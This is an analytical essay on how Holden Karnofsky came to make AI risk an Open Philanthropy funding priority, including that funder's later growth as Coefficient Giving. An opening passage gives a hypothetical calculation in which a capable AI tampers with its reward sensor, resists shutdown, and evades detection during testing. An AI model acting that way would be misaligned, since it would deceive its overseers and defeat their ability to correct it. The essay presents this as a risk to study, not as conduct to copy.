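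He explained one problem in reinforcement learning in detail. A system that plays an Atari game receives the score as its reward, and it can raise the score only by playing well. A more capable system that acts in the real world may also be able to interfere with the sensor that measures its reward, so that the sensor always reports the maximum, and then stop people from switching it off or repairing the sensor. This would correctly solve the mathematical problem its designers set, even though it would appall them.

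A made-up example shows why testing might not reveal the danger. Suppose a system has 1,000 steps left and can earn at most 1 unit of reward per step. If it does its job honestly, it earns an average of 0.6 per step, or 600 in total. If it spends *k* steps taking over the sensor, during which it earns nothing, and then receives the maximum for the rest, it earns:

1,000 − *k*

Tampering therefore earns more than honest work whenever *k* is less than 400. A less capable system that would need 500 steps to take over the sensor does better by working honestly, and it passes every test. A more capable system with the same goal needs only 50 steps and can earn 950 by tampering. It also has a reason to resist being switched off, since each remaining step is worth 1 unit to it.

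Karnofsky wanted researchers to find a way for a system to learn to pursue the real goal, even when it can observe that goal only indirectly. The example supports his view that the problem is tractable because it doesn't depend on knowing in detail how future AI will work. Any system that learns from a measurable reward could pursue the reward instead of the goal, and researchers can study this problem in small systems. It is much harder to know whether a solution that works in a small system will still work in a very capable one.

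He was less sure about research on policy and misuse and called his view of it preliminary. He thought the grants would at least increase the number of technically trained people who had considered the risks, even if nothing else came of the work.

### Staff time before money

Open Philanthropy mainly committed senior staff time, which it considered scarcer than its money. There were few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones it could recommend without much investigation, and Karnofsky admitted that he normally preferred causes with plenty of them. He accepted the shortage because he expected a year of work to uncover better opportunities. Staff planned to talk to researchers, identify the most important technical problems, look for people who could analyse policy, and support fellowships and other training. After about a year, Open Philanthropy would formally review its progress and decide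 again how to allocate its staff.

Karnofsky ended the post with a list of reservations. He thought his forecast was highly debatable and that planning for such a distant and poorly understood danger might be futile. Catastrophic accidents might prove easy to prevent, which would make early safety work look like a waste. He worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community, the network of people trying to do as much good as possible, had become an echo chamber. He also thought journalists had exaggerated the dangers, and that publicity from Open Philanthropy could make this worse and lead to bad regulation.

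### Twenty-five conversations

To get views from outside that circle, Open Philanthropy approached AI researchers it didn't know well and made a particular effort to reach sceptics. By the time of the post, it had requested 35 conversations and held 25. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs, and the rest with students or junior researchers at leading departments and labs.

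The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers hadn't spent much time on the question, but they generally seemed to support Open Philanthropy's views and goals. Karnofsky said the conversations had made the staff slightly more positive about the cause.

He was right to say only slightly. The staff had talked to "a couple" of highly sceptical researchers, and a few prominent ones who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. If a couple means two, sceptics made up 2 of the 25 people interviewed, or 8%. If all ten missing conversations had also been with sceptics, the share would have been 12 of 35, or 34%. The missing conversations could therefore matter a lot, though 34% is the extreme case, since some of the ten may just not have found the time yet.

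The conversations were also confidential and often short, so nobody else could check the staff's impressions. The researchers were talking to an organization about to start funding research in their field, which gave them a reason to be polite. Mild approval from people who have hardly considered a question is not much evidence about the answer. Still, the conversations showed that Open Philanthropy could discuss AI risk with mainstream researchers without being dismissed, which mattered for its plan to fund them.

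A year later, Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, reported that the case for prioritizing AI risk still held. Few other funders had entered the field, and finding common ground with academics had been easier than expected. Open Philanthropy had made large grants to groups led by Russell at Berkeley and Bengio in Montreal. Dewey was much less confident about policy research, and said Open Philanthropy didn't know how to build that field.

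He also explained that Open Philanthropy hoped to judge its work by tracking whether the fields it funded were growing, since nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-term future. This gave the programme a feedback loop, but a field can attract many more researchers without making AI any less dangerous.

### The forecast ten years on

Dewey restated the forecast as a chance of more than 10% by 2036, because he didn't want Open Philanthropy to keep saying "20 years" every year.

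AI has advanced enormously since 2016. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an August 2026 guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. They say its capabilities are doubling about every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. They find evidence of rapid progress towards AI that does AI research by itself, but think it is less clear how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be.

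In a September 2026 post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking writes that many experts now think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they had expected, possibly within a few years. The writer's own forecast has also shortened because of the pace of progress, the rise of AI coding agents, AI companies' revenue and daily use of the tools. This is one funder's account of expert opinion, not a survey, and the writer admits to being uncertain. In 2016 Karnofsky was fairly confident that further investigation would not push his estimate below 10%, and ten years later his successors' estimates have moved in the opposite direction.

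The forecast has not yet come true. AI that writes most of a programmer's code still can't do most of the world's jobs unaided, and nothing comparable to the industrial revolution has happened. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* emphasizes that "transformative AI" refers to an extremely large change, well beyond what people usually mean by a transformative technology.

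Even in 2036 the forecast will be hard to score. If transformative AI has arrived by then, the evidence will favour a forecast of 10% over one of 1% by a factor of ten. If it hasn't, the evidence will favour the 1% forecast by a factor of only 1.1, because the two forecasts imply 90% and 99% chances of that outcome. Karnofsky also said "at least" 10%, so he never claimed that transformative AI probably would not arrive. And one of the three conditions in his detailed definition depends on what people "ultimately" credit with causing the transition, which they may not agree on until long after 2036.

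### From a million dollars to a billion

Funding grew slowly at first. In 2017, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Good Ventures, gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit through their foundation, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Dewey described this as an active partnership, unlike an ordinary grant. By 2025, Open Philanthropy had made more than 320 AI grants worth over $450 million, according to its programme page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

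Open Philanthropy then changed its name. By January 2026 one of its grantees, the research group FAR.AI, was thanking "Coefficient Giving (previously Open Philanthropy)" in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Under the new name, its spending has risen steeply. Coefficient Giving gives these figures for the money it has committed:

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
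|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | over $150 million by September |

In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to the AI work, almost 300 times its 2015 grant to FLI. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous alignment research. It has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI.

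Staff time is still the main constraint, as it was in 2016, but Coefficient Giving now deals with it differently. Karnofsky's principles for the programme included getting a lot of advice and thinking at length before any major grant. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. The change follows from the shorter forecast, since a year of deliberation would use up much of the remaining time if transformative AI is only a few years away. But Karnofsky urged caution because well-meant work in this field could easily do harm, and making larger grants faster doesn't reduce that risk.

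The cause is also less neglected than it was. FAR.AI's other supporters include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, plans to give away at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Only part of that is for "AI resilience", which covers the safety of AI models, protection for young users and preparation for biological threats. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that more money may follow when AI companies go public. Coefficient Giving says it is already helping organizations grow so they can use such money well.

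Safety work is still a very small share of AI spending, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on making AI more capable. In 2016 Karnofsky could argue that the work was neglected because hardly anyone else would pay for it. Anyone making that case now has to argue that the work is small compared with the problem, which is harder to show because nobody knows how much safety research would be enough.

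### Regulation

In 2015 the staff wrote in the cause report that it would be premature to advocate regulation, since people didn't understand the risks or the options well enough. They guessed that grants in this field would make bad regulation less likely, partly because governments might worry less if they saw computer scientists taking the risks seriously. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that regulating AI at that time would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive", because it could slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He also feared that people paid to study misuse would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible. He was still willing to fund careful analysis of whether and when governments should intervene, even if the answer was that they shouldn't for the foreseeable future.

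The funder has since become much more active in policy. By 2025 it was inviting proposals on policy development, international governance and law. Forbes India reports that Tuna and Moskovitz's grants have supported policy advocacy and lobbying. Tuna compares AI to nuclear power, which she thinks the United States regulated almost out of existence after early accidents. In her view, more thoughtful regulation earlier could have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. In 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

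It is hard to say whether this is a reversal. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy said that it had no institutional view on AI and that its programme staff often disagreed, so there is no official position to compare with Karnofsky's. He had also limited his objection to the AI of 2016, which he thought posed few risks, so someone who agreed with him then could consistently support rules for the far more capable systems of 2026. Tuna shares his fear of clumsy regulation, but Karnofsky worried that governments would act before they understood the technology, while Tuna worries that they will overreact if they wait for an accident.

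## Which considerations changed between 2012 and 2016

When Karnofsky made the case for AI risk in May 2016, he promised to explain later how his thinking had changed. He did so that September in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. The change he considered most important was about why so few people with relevant expertise had endorsed MIRI's arguments, and had little to do with how AI works.

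### What the experts' silence meant

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that the more important a subject is, the more likely it is to have a community of credentialed experts. The Institute's staff didn't seem to be the experts on AI risk, so he thought they must be elsewhere, probably among computer scientists. If those experts ignored the Institute, the simplest explanation was that they knew of strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to present them. His best guess was that the counterarguments involved the difference between tools and agents. By 2015 he thought that the supposed experts had never engaged with the question.

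Some made-up numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose a donor starts at even odds on whether experts have a strong counterargument. If they have one, there is a 90% chance that they stay silent, because they see no point in arguing. If they have examined the Institute's case and found no strong counterargument, many of them should speak up in support, so the chance of silence is only 10%. Silence then favours the counterargument by:

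0.9 / 0.1 = 9 to 1

The donor should now be 90% sure that a strong counterargument exists. But if the experts have simply not looked, they will probably be silent even though they have no counterargument. With an 80% chance of silence in that case, the ratio becomes:

0.9 / 0.8 ≈ 1.1 to 1

The probability of a strong counterargument is then about 53%, which is hardly different from where the donor started.

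The odds fall even if the donor isn't certain that nobody has looked. If experts without a counterargument are as likely to have looked as not, the chance of silence is halfway between 10% and 80%, or 45%, and the odds fall from 9:1 to 2:1.

This correction removes a reason to doubt the Institute without giving a reason to believe it, so the odds return to roughly even. Experts who haven't examined an argument can't have established that it is sound, and there could still be a strong counterargument that nobody has thought of. Once Karnofsky stopped relying on the experts' silence, he had to judge the arguments himself, which he had felt unqualified to do in his first years at GiveWell.

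### What he expected and what he saw

Karnofsky had expected the people best qualified to comment on MIRI's ideas to have good reasons for rejecting them. He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI and machine learning. From their accounts, most of their colleagues seemed uninterested in MIRI's subjects or reluctant to discuss them for fear of looking unserious, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. This evidence was second-hand, and the colleagues' silence is even harder to interpret because a fear of looking unserious would also keep researchers quiet if they agreed with MIRI.

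GiveWell's staff began a brief investigation of AI risk in January 2014 and interviewed a few researchers. If Karnofsky's old explanation had been right, this was a good opportunity to hear the counterarguments. That June, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, by his colleague Alexander Berger, ranked AI third among the leading candidates, behind biosecurity and geoengineering research. Berger was inclined to defer to most AI researchers, who didn't seem to consider the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents a substantial risk. But he hadn't seen any credible researchers defend that view rigorously in public. He suggested paying for a rigorous public assessment, even if it concluded that they were right not to worry. This would have been a direct test because experts would have had to examine the question.

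Karnofsky added a note to Berger's post saying that he found the cause considerably more promising. He wanted to know whether researchers were doing so little out of "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or were failing to act when action might help. He guessed the second, and hoped to make AI a priority if he was right. So he had begun to abandon his old explanation before the event that he later said had affected him most.

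That event was the reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, it received a lot of positive attention, including from public figures. Stuart Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky also got the impression from friends in the field that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

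The friends' reports are the most useful part of this evidence, since researchers can't have a considered answer to points they have never heard. Praise from public figures is weak evidence of what experts think. Russell was an expert, but his opinion wasn't entirely new to GiveWell, which had interviewed him in February 2014. That June, Berger had named him, along with MIRI, as someone who thought there was important work to do immediately.

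Karnofsky also read what critics of Bostrom's book wrote and wasn't persuaded. In the 2015 cause report, he and his colleagues described *The Myth of AI*, a discussion on the website Edge, as broadly representative of the case against worrying. They agreed with Russell that many of the critics had missed the point. Some discussed conscious machines with hostile emotions, while Bostrom feared a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal. Stronger objections could have existed elsewhere, but the staff had also asked senior computer scientists for better arguments.

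None of the AI researchers whose views Karnofsky saw used anything like his distinction between tools and agents. He concluded that the distinction probably didn't explain their lack of interest, and that it was less likely to be important. The first conclusion is reasonable, because researchers who had relied on the distinction would probably have mentioned it. The second is harder to defend, because if they hadn't thought much about the subject, their failure to mention an argument is weak evidence against it, just as their failure to endorse MIRI was weak evidence against MIRI. Karnofsky's technical reasons for losing confidence in tools were better, though the August 2015 cause report still listed the possibility that powerful tools would arrive before agents.

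The book's success also fits Karnofsky's 2012 complaint that better arguments would have won the Institute more impressive supporters. When Bostrom argued similar claims more carefully, people with better credentials started to take them seriously. Some experts may therefore have ignored the Institute because they had seen only a poor version of its case.

In January 2015, Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt attended the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico for Open Philanthropy, which hoped to learn how mainstream researchers answered arguments like Bostrom's. Soon afterwards, Open Philanthropy said in its update on catastrophic risks that the conference had changed its thinking considerably. The open letter that followed the conference made it "fairly clear" to the staff that a wide variety of experts saw real risks in AI and thought useful research could begin. Karnofsky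 considered the letter too broad to be a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. But from everything he knew, including the reports from Puerto Rico, he concluded that he had been wrong to guess that strong hidden counterarguments existed.

Karnofsky was probably too confident about this. The organizers of the Puerto Rico conference were already worried about AI, and a researcher who found the subject silly had little reason to attend. The 2016 interviews had the same weakness, because several likely sceptics declined to take part. He had therefore looked for counterarguments mostly among people willing to talk about the risk. He had much better evidence that researchers hadn't engaged with the question, and that was enough for him to stop treating their silence as a refutation.

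Karnofsky came to believe that no field could claim to be "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. The risks combine technical and social questions, don't correspond to any recognizable near-term problem, and don't belong naturally to any branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI. This gave him a reason to listen to MIRI, though people who have thought longest about a question can still be wrong. Open Philanthropy's advisers remained unimpressed by most of MIRI's research.

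He also changed how he would treat the next strange idea that might be very important. He would investigate it for longer and need less proof that experts had ignored it without having an answer. He still wouldn't bet on an idea he hadn't investigated thoroughly.

### A better opinion of effective altruism

Karnofsky also changed his opinion of the part of the effective altruism community that he hadn't met through GiveWell's recommendations, including Vassar and Shulman. He had liked these people from the start because they reasoned explicitly and cared more about intense debate than about politeness. But he suspected that this was a weakness of his own, and that he and they both gave too much weight to arguments in a style they enjoyed. They had few impressive accomplishments, and in his experience some were difficult to work with. When he tried their arguments on friends, the usual response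 was that they "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

Many of Karnofsky's contacts thought he was using an "absurdity heuristic", rejecting ideas because they sounded absurd. He granted that this may have been a factor, even a major one. His conscious reason for doubting their views was that they drew very unusual conclusions from short arguments and had little practical experience, so they had probably overlooked something that more experienced people would have noticed.

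He therefore tried to become more like people with major achievements. If he was right to do so, learning more about the community's favourite causes should have moved him towards conventionally successful people's opinions, but it moved him away from them. He came to think that such people were often too busy to consider these questions carefully, or had developed habits of thought that suited only their own work.

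Karnofsky also cited Open Philanthropy's comparisons of causes between 2013 and 2015. Several causes that the community was excited about, including farm animal welfare and biosecurity, did very well by Open Philanthropy's criteria. He found that key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute generally expected to give positive reasons for thinking that a scenario was at least 1% or 10% likely. He was particularly impressed by how critically Shulman read the research he relied on. The community's organizations had also lasted longer and run better than Karnofsky had predicted, though he thought it was too early to judge what most of them had achieved.

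The agreement about causes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two sides were not independent. Berger wrote in 2014 that most of the people GiveWell could find who made broad comparisons of catastrophic risks had connections to the effective altruism community, and that GiveWell itself had strong ties to it. If the staff got much of their advice on such risks from the community, that would help explain why they came to share some of its priorities.

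Karnofsky also risked counting the same evidence twice. His opinion of the community had improved largely because it recognized AI risk early, and this made him more inclined to believe that it had thought its arguments through, including those about AI. Suppose the reception of *Superintelligence* triples the odds that AI risk is serious. If the community then looks wise for having predicted this, and that triples the odds again, one event has raised them ninefold. Evidence from other subjects, such as the quality of Shulman's reasoning, doesn't have this problem.

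In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, the published summary of the longer document, Karnofsky (2016) acknowledged that his changes of mind had influenced one another, but he didn't estimate how much each had contributed. He also mentioned his changing social circle, which he considered a minor factor.

### Doing without feedback loops

In 2007 Karnofsky believed that any one person's reasoning was extremely unreliable. He thought good ideas usually came from feedback loops and competition, and he hoped GiveWell would bring better feedback to charity. AI risk seemed to him a particularly strong example of a cause whose supporters relied on reasoning alone. By 2016 he still thought feedback was powerful but no longer considered it necessary.

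Part of Karnofsky's evidence came from philanthropy. One of GiveWell Labs' first projects was to scan 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, and the staff also asked large foundations about their successes and disappointments. Karnofsky was surprised by how many successes there were and how impressive they seemed. Many had produced results fairly close to what the funders originally wanted, despite little feedback.

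He also read history in his spare time, and concluded that Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and DARPA, the American military's research agency, had produced great value with very little competition or accountability. Many scientists seemed to have reached correct views by reasoning from sparse facts. He cited Immanuel Kant's work on astronomy and Svante Arrhenius's on the greenhouse effect. Jeremy Bentham, who pioneered utilitarianism, had used simple logic to reach moral conclusions that many people found repugnant, and a remarkable number of those conclusions now looked far-sighted. Even people who had tried to predict the long-term future had been right often enough that he no longer thought such attempts were futile.

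The obvious problem is survivorship bias, which Karnofsky had warned donors about when he criticized the Institute in 2012. A list of 100 successes omits similar projects that failed. The same list could result from 1,000 attempts with a 10% success rate or 100,000 attempts with a 0.1% success rate.

Karnofsky recognized this problem and answered that a few of the largest and most prominent foundations accounted for many of the successes, so they were unlikely to be the lucky few among an enormous number of foundations. This reply is good but incomplete, because a large foundation also makes many grants. If it makes 5,000, each with a 0.2% chance of a major success, it would average ten major successes. Judging whether it chose well would require counting its failures too, and Karnofsky gave no such count.

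His evidence about scientists is better, because many of them succeeded more than once. Suppose that 10,000 people each make two bold guesses, and each guess has a 1% chance of being right by luck. About 200 people will get at least one right, but only about one person will get both right. If many people have made important contributions in separate fields, luck is probably not the whole explanation. But even if some people reason unusually well, a funder still has to recognize them before they have proved it.

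Karnofsky's best test was to check whether famous scientists had been badly wrong about subjects other than the ones that made them famous. This way, he wasn't choosing people because they had been right about the subject he was checking. He found fewer mistakes than he had expected, though he linked to an account of one, the chemist Linus Pauling's advocacy of vitamin C. He did this only occasionally and kept no good records of his reading.

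Bentham is a weaker example. Karnofsky quoted a Wikipedia list of positions that modern readers admire Bentham for, such as equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery, and such a list probably leaves out his mistakes. People later agreeing with a moral view is also different from a prediction coming true, especially if the philosopher helped persuade them.

A scan of successes also leaves out projects that did harm. In the interview *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Karnofsky said that philanthropy had changed the world "for the better and for the worse". This matters for AI, where he thought well-meant work could easily backfire.

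In his summary, Karnofsky wrote that even after allowing for survivorship bias, the successes seemed frequent and important enough to be worth trying to emulate. His evidence supports this modest claim but doesn't establish how often speculative projects succeed. He acknowledged that history also contains many failures of planning and prediction.

It also doesn't answer his main argument from feedback loops in 2012, which was against switching on an untested AGI. A foundation that funds a project without feedback usually loses only its money if the project fails, but people might not survive a similar failure with an AGI. The engineers at Bell Labs could also test what they built, even though they faced little competition. Karnofsky could therefore become more willing to fund speculative research while remaining just as worried about launching an AGI based on theory alone.

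### The claims of 2012, one by one

This table compares the main claims in the 2012 post with what Karnofsky wrote in 2016 about AI risk and his change of mind.

| Claim in 2012 | Karnofsky's position in 2016 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Objection 1: an AGI built to be "Friendly" would very probably end in disaster | No new estimate | Not revisited |
| Objection 2: tools are the natural and safer way to build AGI | Agents may be easier to build, and tools may be hard to understand | Weakened |
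| Objection 3: theory written in advance will very probably be irrelevant | Some technical work is worth doing now | Weakened |
| Objection 3: friendliness may be "baked in" to intelligence | No direct answer | Not revisited |
| Track record: the Institute is unfocused and badly run | MIRI has improved | Weakened |
| Track record: the lack of impressive endorsements counts against the Institute's case | No field has the relevant experts | Withdrawn for AI risk |
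| Tiny chances: enormous stakes can't justify a donation with almost no chance of success | Same view, but key staff at MIRI don't use the argument | Kept |
| Existential risk is a promising cause | AI risk is an outstanding opportunity within it | Kept and strengthened |
| If the Institute's work has any effect on the risk of extinction, it will increase it | No direct answer | Not revisited |

Some of these entries simplify his position. On Objection 3, Karnofsky wrote in May 2016 that he had previously put a lot of weight on the argument that future AI would be too different from today's for early technical work to matter. He changed his mind because he had come to expect advanced AI sooner and had learned about technical problems. In 2012 he thought there was a more than 90% chance that the Friendly/Unfriendly distinction would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant, but by 2015 he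 regarded the value alignment problem as "a real risk". He must have become less confident that the distinction wouldn't matter, but he never gave a new figure, and he could have called the problem a real risk even if he still put the chance at 80%.

The claim about tiny chances also became less clear in practice. In his June 2014 note, Karnofsky wrote that the stakes justified work on AI "even at a relatively low probability of having impact". This didn't contradict his earlier claim, since a low probability isn't an infinitesimal one, but he didn't explain how low it could be before he would reject the argument.

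### Which changes were enough

Open Philanthropy's priorities in early 2015 help separate the effect of the main change from the others. By then Karnofsky had changed his mind about the experts, but he changed his forecast for transformative AI only during that year. Open Philanthropy considered AI risk highly important, but it made biosecurity its top priority and put AI in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms (solar disturbances that can damage power grids). It also didn't know what would be left to fund after Musk's $10 million. Karnofsky wondered whether the events that had convinced him had convinced so many others that the cause was no longer neglected.

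So Karnofsky's new view of the experts seems to have been enough to make AI one of several priorities, but not the largest. AI became a higher priority after the staff studied the Future of Life Institute's applications, Dewey surveyed the field, and Karnofsky came to expect advanced AI sooner. This comparison can't fully isolate the effect of his view of the experts, because his opinions of effective altruism and feedback loops were changing during the same years.

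Without this change, probably none of the others would have been enough. If experts had a strong argument that advanced AI wasn't dangerous, an earlier forecast arrival date would only mean that a harmless technology was coming sooner. Caring less about feedback loops makes thousands of speculative projects look better, so it gives no special reason to choose AI. MIRI's better management was a reason to fund MIRI, but not to worry about AI. The belief that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" can't explain the reversal, because GiveWell (2010) had published it two years before the critical post.

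### What he left unanswered

Karnofsky could support work on AI risk without answering every objection from 2012, because several were to the Institute's plan and Open Philanthropy could pay for other research. But he had claimed that the Institute, if it had any effect, would increase the danger by encouraging people to build agents. That claim was still relevant to MIRI, which Open Philanthropy funded in 2016. He had become less sure that people could build good tools, which weakens the claim, but he didn't say whether he still held it.

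He also left open a smaller doubt, whether a very powerful Unfriendly AGI would attack people at all. In 2012 he had compared people facing such a machine to mosquitoes facing humans. Humans are far more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to eliminate them in many places, but haven't managed to, and might well prefer to negotiate if they could. The 2015 cause report contains a related doubt, that a superior intelligence with a bad goal wouldn't necessarily come to dominate the world.

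Objection 1 is the most important omission. It was never a reason to think that AI was safe. If even a carefully checked AGI would probably end in disaster, the case for worrying about AI becomes stronger. The chance of a catastrophe of this kind is roughly:

P(people launch a very powerful agent) × P(disaster if they do)

In 2012 Karnofsky thought an untested agent would be more than 90% likely to cause a catastrophe, but he expected people to build tools instead. Suppose this expectation kept the chance of anyone building such an agent at 10%. The chance of a catastrophe would then be about 9%. If his doubts about tools later raised the chance of someone building the agent to 30%, the chance of a catastrophe would triple to about 27%.

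In May 2016, however, Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall. This is consistent with his earlier 90% figure, which was for an agent launched without any experiments, if the precautions he expected people to take included gradual testing. But he didn't compare the two estimates, so readers couldn't tell whether he still believed the first one or, if not, what had replaced it.

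## Was the reversal principled?

Karnofsky never went back to some of his own objections, but people can have good reasons for changing their minds without answering everything they once said. A reversal is principled if it passes four tests:

- The person responded to new evidence, not to new interests.
- They had said beforehand what would change their mind.
- They held other causes to the same standard.
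- They gave public reasons that other people could check.

Later success is not a test of whether the reversal was principled. A funder who picks causes at random will sometimes pick an important one, and a careful funder who makes bets with a 10% chance of success will lose most of them. Karnofsky's forecast allowed for a 90% chance that transformative AI would not arrive by 2036, so he could have reasoned well even if it didn't. The progress of AI since 2016 is slight evidence about his judgement, but he couldn't have used it as a reason at the time. A long series of such decisions would be better evidence, because luck tends to average out.

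### The conditions he set in 2012

Karnofsky ended the 2012 post with a section called "How I might change my views". His main promise there was to consider up to 50,000 words of authorized replies. He said that poor material could lower his opinion, which gave the Institute a reason to choose carefully. The Institute used less than 30% of the limit, and Karnofsky kept his promise by reading and answering what it sent.

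He added that more impressive achievements or endorsements might also change his views, and elsewhere in the post he was more specific. If new arguments persuaded him that the Institute was an outstanding place to give, he would probably try to raise money for it. This table compares his conditions with the account of his change of mind that he wrote for Open Philanthropy in September 2016:

| What could move him, according to the 2012 post | What had happened by 2016 | Effect on him |
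|---|---|---|
| Clear answers to his three objections | The Institute's replies, fewer than 14,000 words | He gives them no credit |
| Impressive endorsements | Stuart Russell accepted that there was a value alignment problem | Large, but for the problem and not for MIRI's work |
| Statements from Thiel and Kurzweil that backed the Institute's specific views | He mentions none | None |
| Impressive achievements | The community around MIRI had drawn attention to a neglected problem | He called this "genuine early insight and impact" |
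| A better-run Institute | MIRI had improved its operations | Small |

The endorsements are the closest example of other people meeting a condition Karnofsky had set. But all his conditions were for changing his opinion of the Institute. He didn't say in 2012 what would persuade him to make AI risk a priority, and the Institute could have failed every condition even if the cause deserved money.

In a June 2014 note on Berger's post, Karnofsky said he hoped to make AI a priority if researchers were neglecting useful work. Open Philanthropy made it one nine months later. The note is good evidence that he didn't invent his reasons afterwards, but it was a loose commitment because he had already said which answer he expected, hadn't said how much evidence would be enough, and would himself judge whether the condition was met.

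Karnofsky's treatment of the endorsements is also awkward. He had asked for them, and when some arrived he counted them in favour of the cause, but he also decided that their absence should never have counted so heavily against it. Both changes strengthened the case for working on AI risk. If researchers had ignored Bostrom's book, he could have attributed that to a lack of interest too, so only a reasoned rejection would still have counted against the cause. He says he would have predicted a bad reception for the book, which would make its reception a real test, but he published this prediction only afterwards.

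### New evidence or new interests

Karnofsky had new evidence by 2016, including the reception of Bostrom's book and progress in deep learning. By this test, his reversal was principled only if he changed his mind because of that evidence.

A financial motive is hard to find. Open Philanthropy was giving money away, and in May 2016 the advisers Karnofsky relied on most worked elsewhere. Amodei and Olah were at Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, and Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford. Karnofsky disclosed in a footnote that Good Ventures was an investor in Vicarious, an AI company, but an investor who hoped to profit from AI would have gained little by publicizing its dangers.

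Belonging to a community is also an interest, and this one needs more explanation. In the 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky called effective altruism the closest thing his organizations had to a natural "peer group". Its growth had brought them attention, donors and strong job candidates, and many of their employees identified with it. Dismissing one of its favourite causes would have hurt his organizations. But he published his 2012 critique even though some of GiveWell's own audience supported the Institute, so he had been willing to disappoint such people before.

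Karnofsky also examined his own motives, under the heading "To what extent was I mistaken?" By "mistaken" he meant that he should have changed his mind sooner and easily could have, or that he had held his old views for bad reasons, such as stubbornness, a wish to avoid low-status people and ideas, logical fallacies, or a failure to understand what he was rejecting. He knew of no good way to tell, but he didn't feel that any of this had happened. He had talked at length with defenders of the opposing view and had asked himself whether he had such motives. He remembered changing his mind gradually, mostly because of new observations. He allowed that his new views might be at least as flawed as his old ones.

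This is candid, but introspection is a poor way to detect bias. Karnofsky was also asking whether bad motives had kept him from changing his mind, when they could equally have helped to change it. Public figures began to take AI risk seriously in 2014 and 2015, so someone who wanted to avoid low-status ideas would have become more open to it then. The best evidence against this explanation is again the June 2014 note, which he wrote before the book came out.

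#### When the ties formed

Karnofsky expected readers to wonder about his changing social circle, and called it a relatively minor factor. The dates matter because a tie formed after May 2016 can't explain the decision. The later entries below come from his September 2016 account and from Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), which discloses several relationships.

| Tie to Karnofsky | Early record of it | Did it exist by May 2016? |
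|---|---|---|
| Amodei takes part in his discussions of AI | Call with Tallinn, May 2011 | Yes |
| Beckstead and Cari Tuna comment on his work | Draft of the 2012 post | Yes |
| Steinhardt advises him | Meeting with MIRI, October 2013 | Yes |
| Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt are close friends | Post of May 2016 | Yes |
| Beckstead is his housemate | Account of September 2016 | The account gives no starting date |
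| Amodei and Christiano are his housemates | OpenAI grant page, March 2017 | The page gives no starting date |
| He is engaged to Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister | OpenAI grant page, March 2017 | The page gives no starting date |
| Amodei works at OpenAI | OpenAI grant page, March 2017 | No |
| He has a seat on OpenAI's board | OpenAI grant page, March 2017 | No |

Amodei, Beckstead and Tuna all read the critical post before Karnofsky published it. He already knew them when he was the Institute's best-known critic, so knowing them can't alone explain why he stopped being one. But he later became closer to some of them and relied on them more. Karnofsky said that some of his increased exposure to the community's views came through Beckstead, who had moved from the Future of Humanity Institute to Open Philanthropy. He described his other housemates as sympathetic to effective altruism but not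 closely involved in it, and said he had little other social contact with the community.

If Karnofsky had simply absorbed the community's opinions, he would probably have adopted more of them. He still thought that much of the community, including the people who impressed him most, cared too little about feedback loops. He rejected the claim that nobody who cares about future generations could rationally donate to GiveWell's top charities, and he remained unconvinced by MIRI's research. But his closest technical advisers held roughly the same position, worried about AI but doubtful about MIRI. His disagreements therefore show his independence from MIRI's circle much more clearly than his independence from his friends.

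#### The echo chamber

Among his reservations about the 2016 decision, Karnofsky warned that his advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing his views too much. He had met his three main advisers through GiveWell and effective altruism. Machine-learning researchers in those circles are more likely than most to take AI risk seriously, so the advisers' agreement was less surprising than agreement among researchers picked at random would have been.

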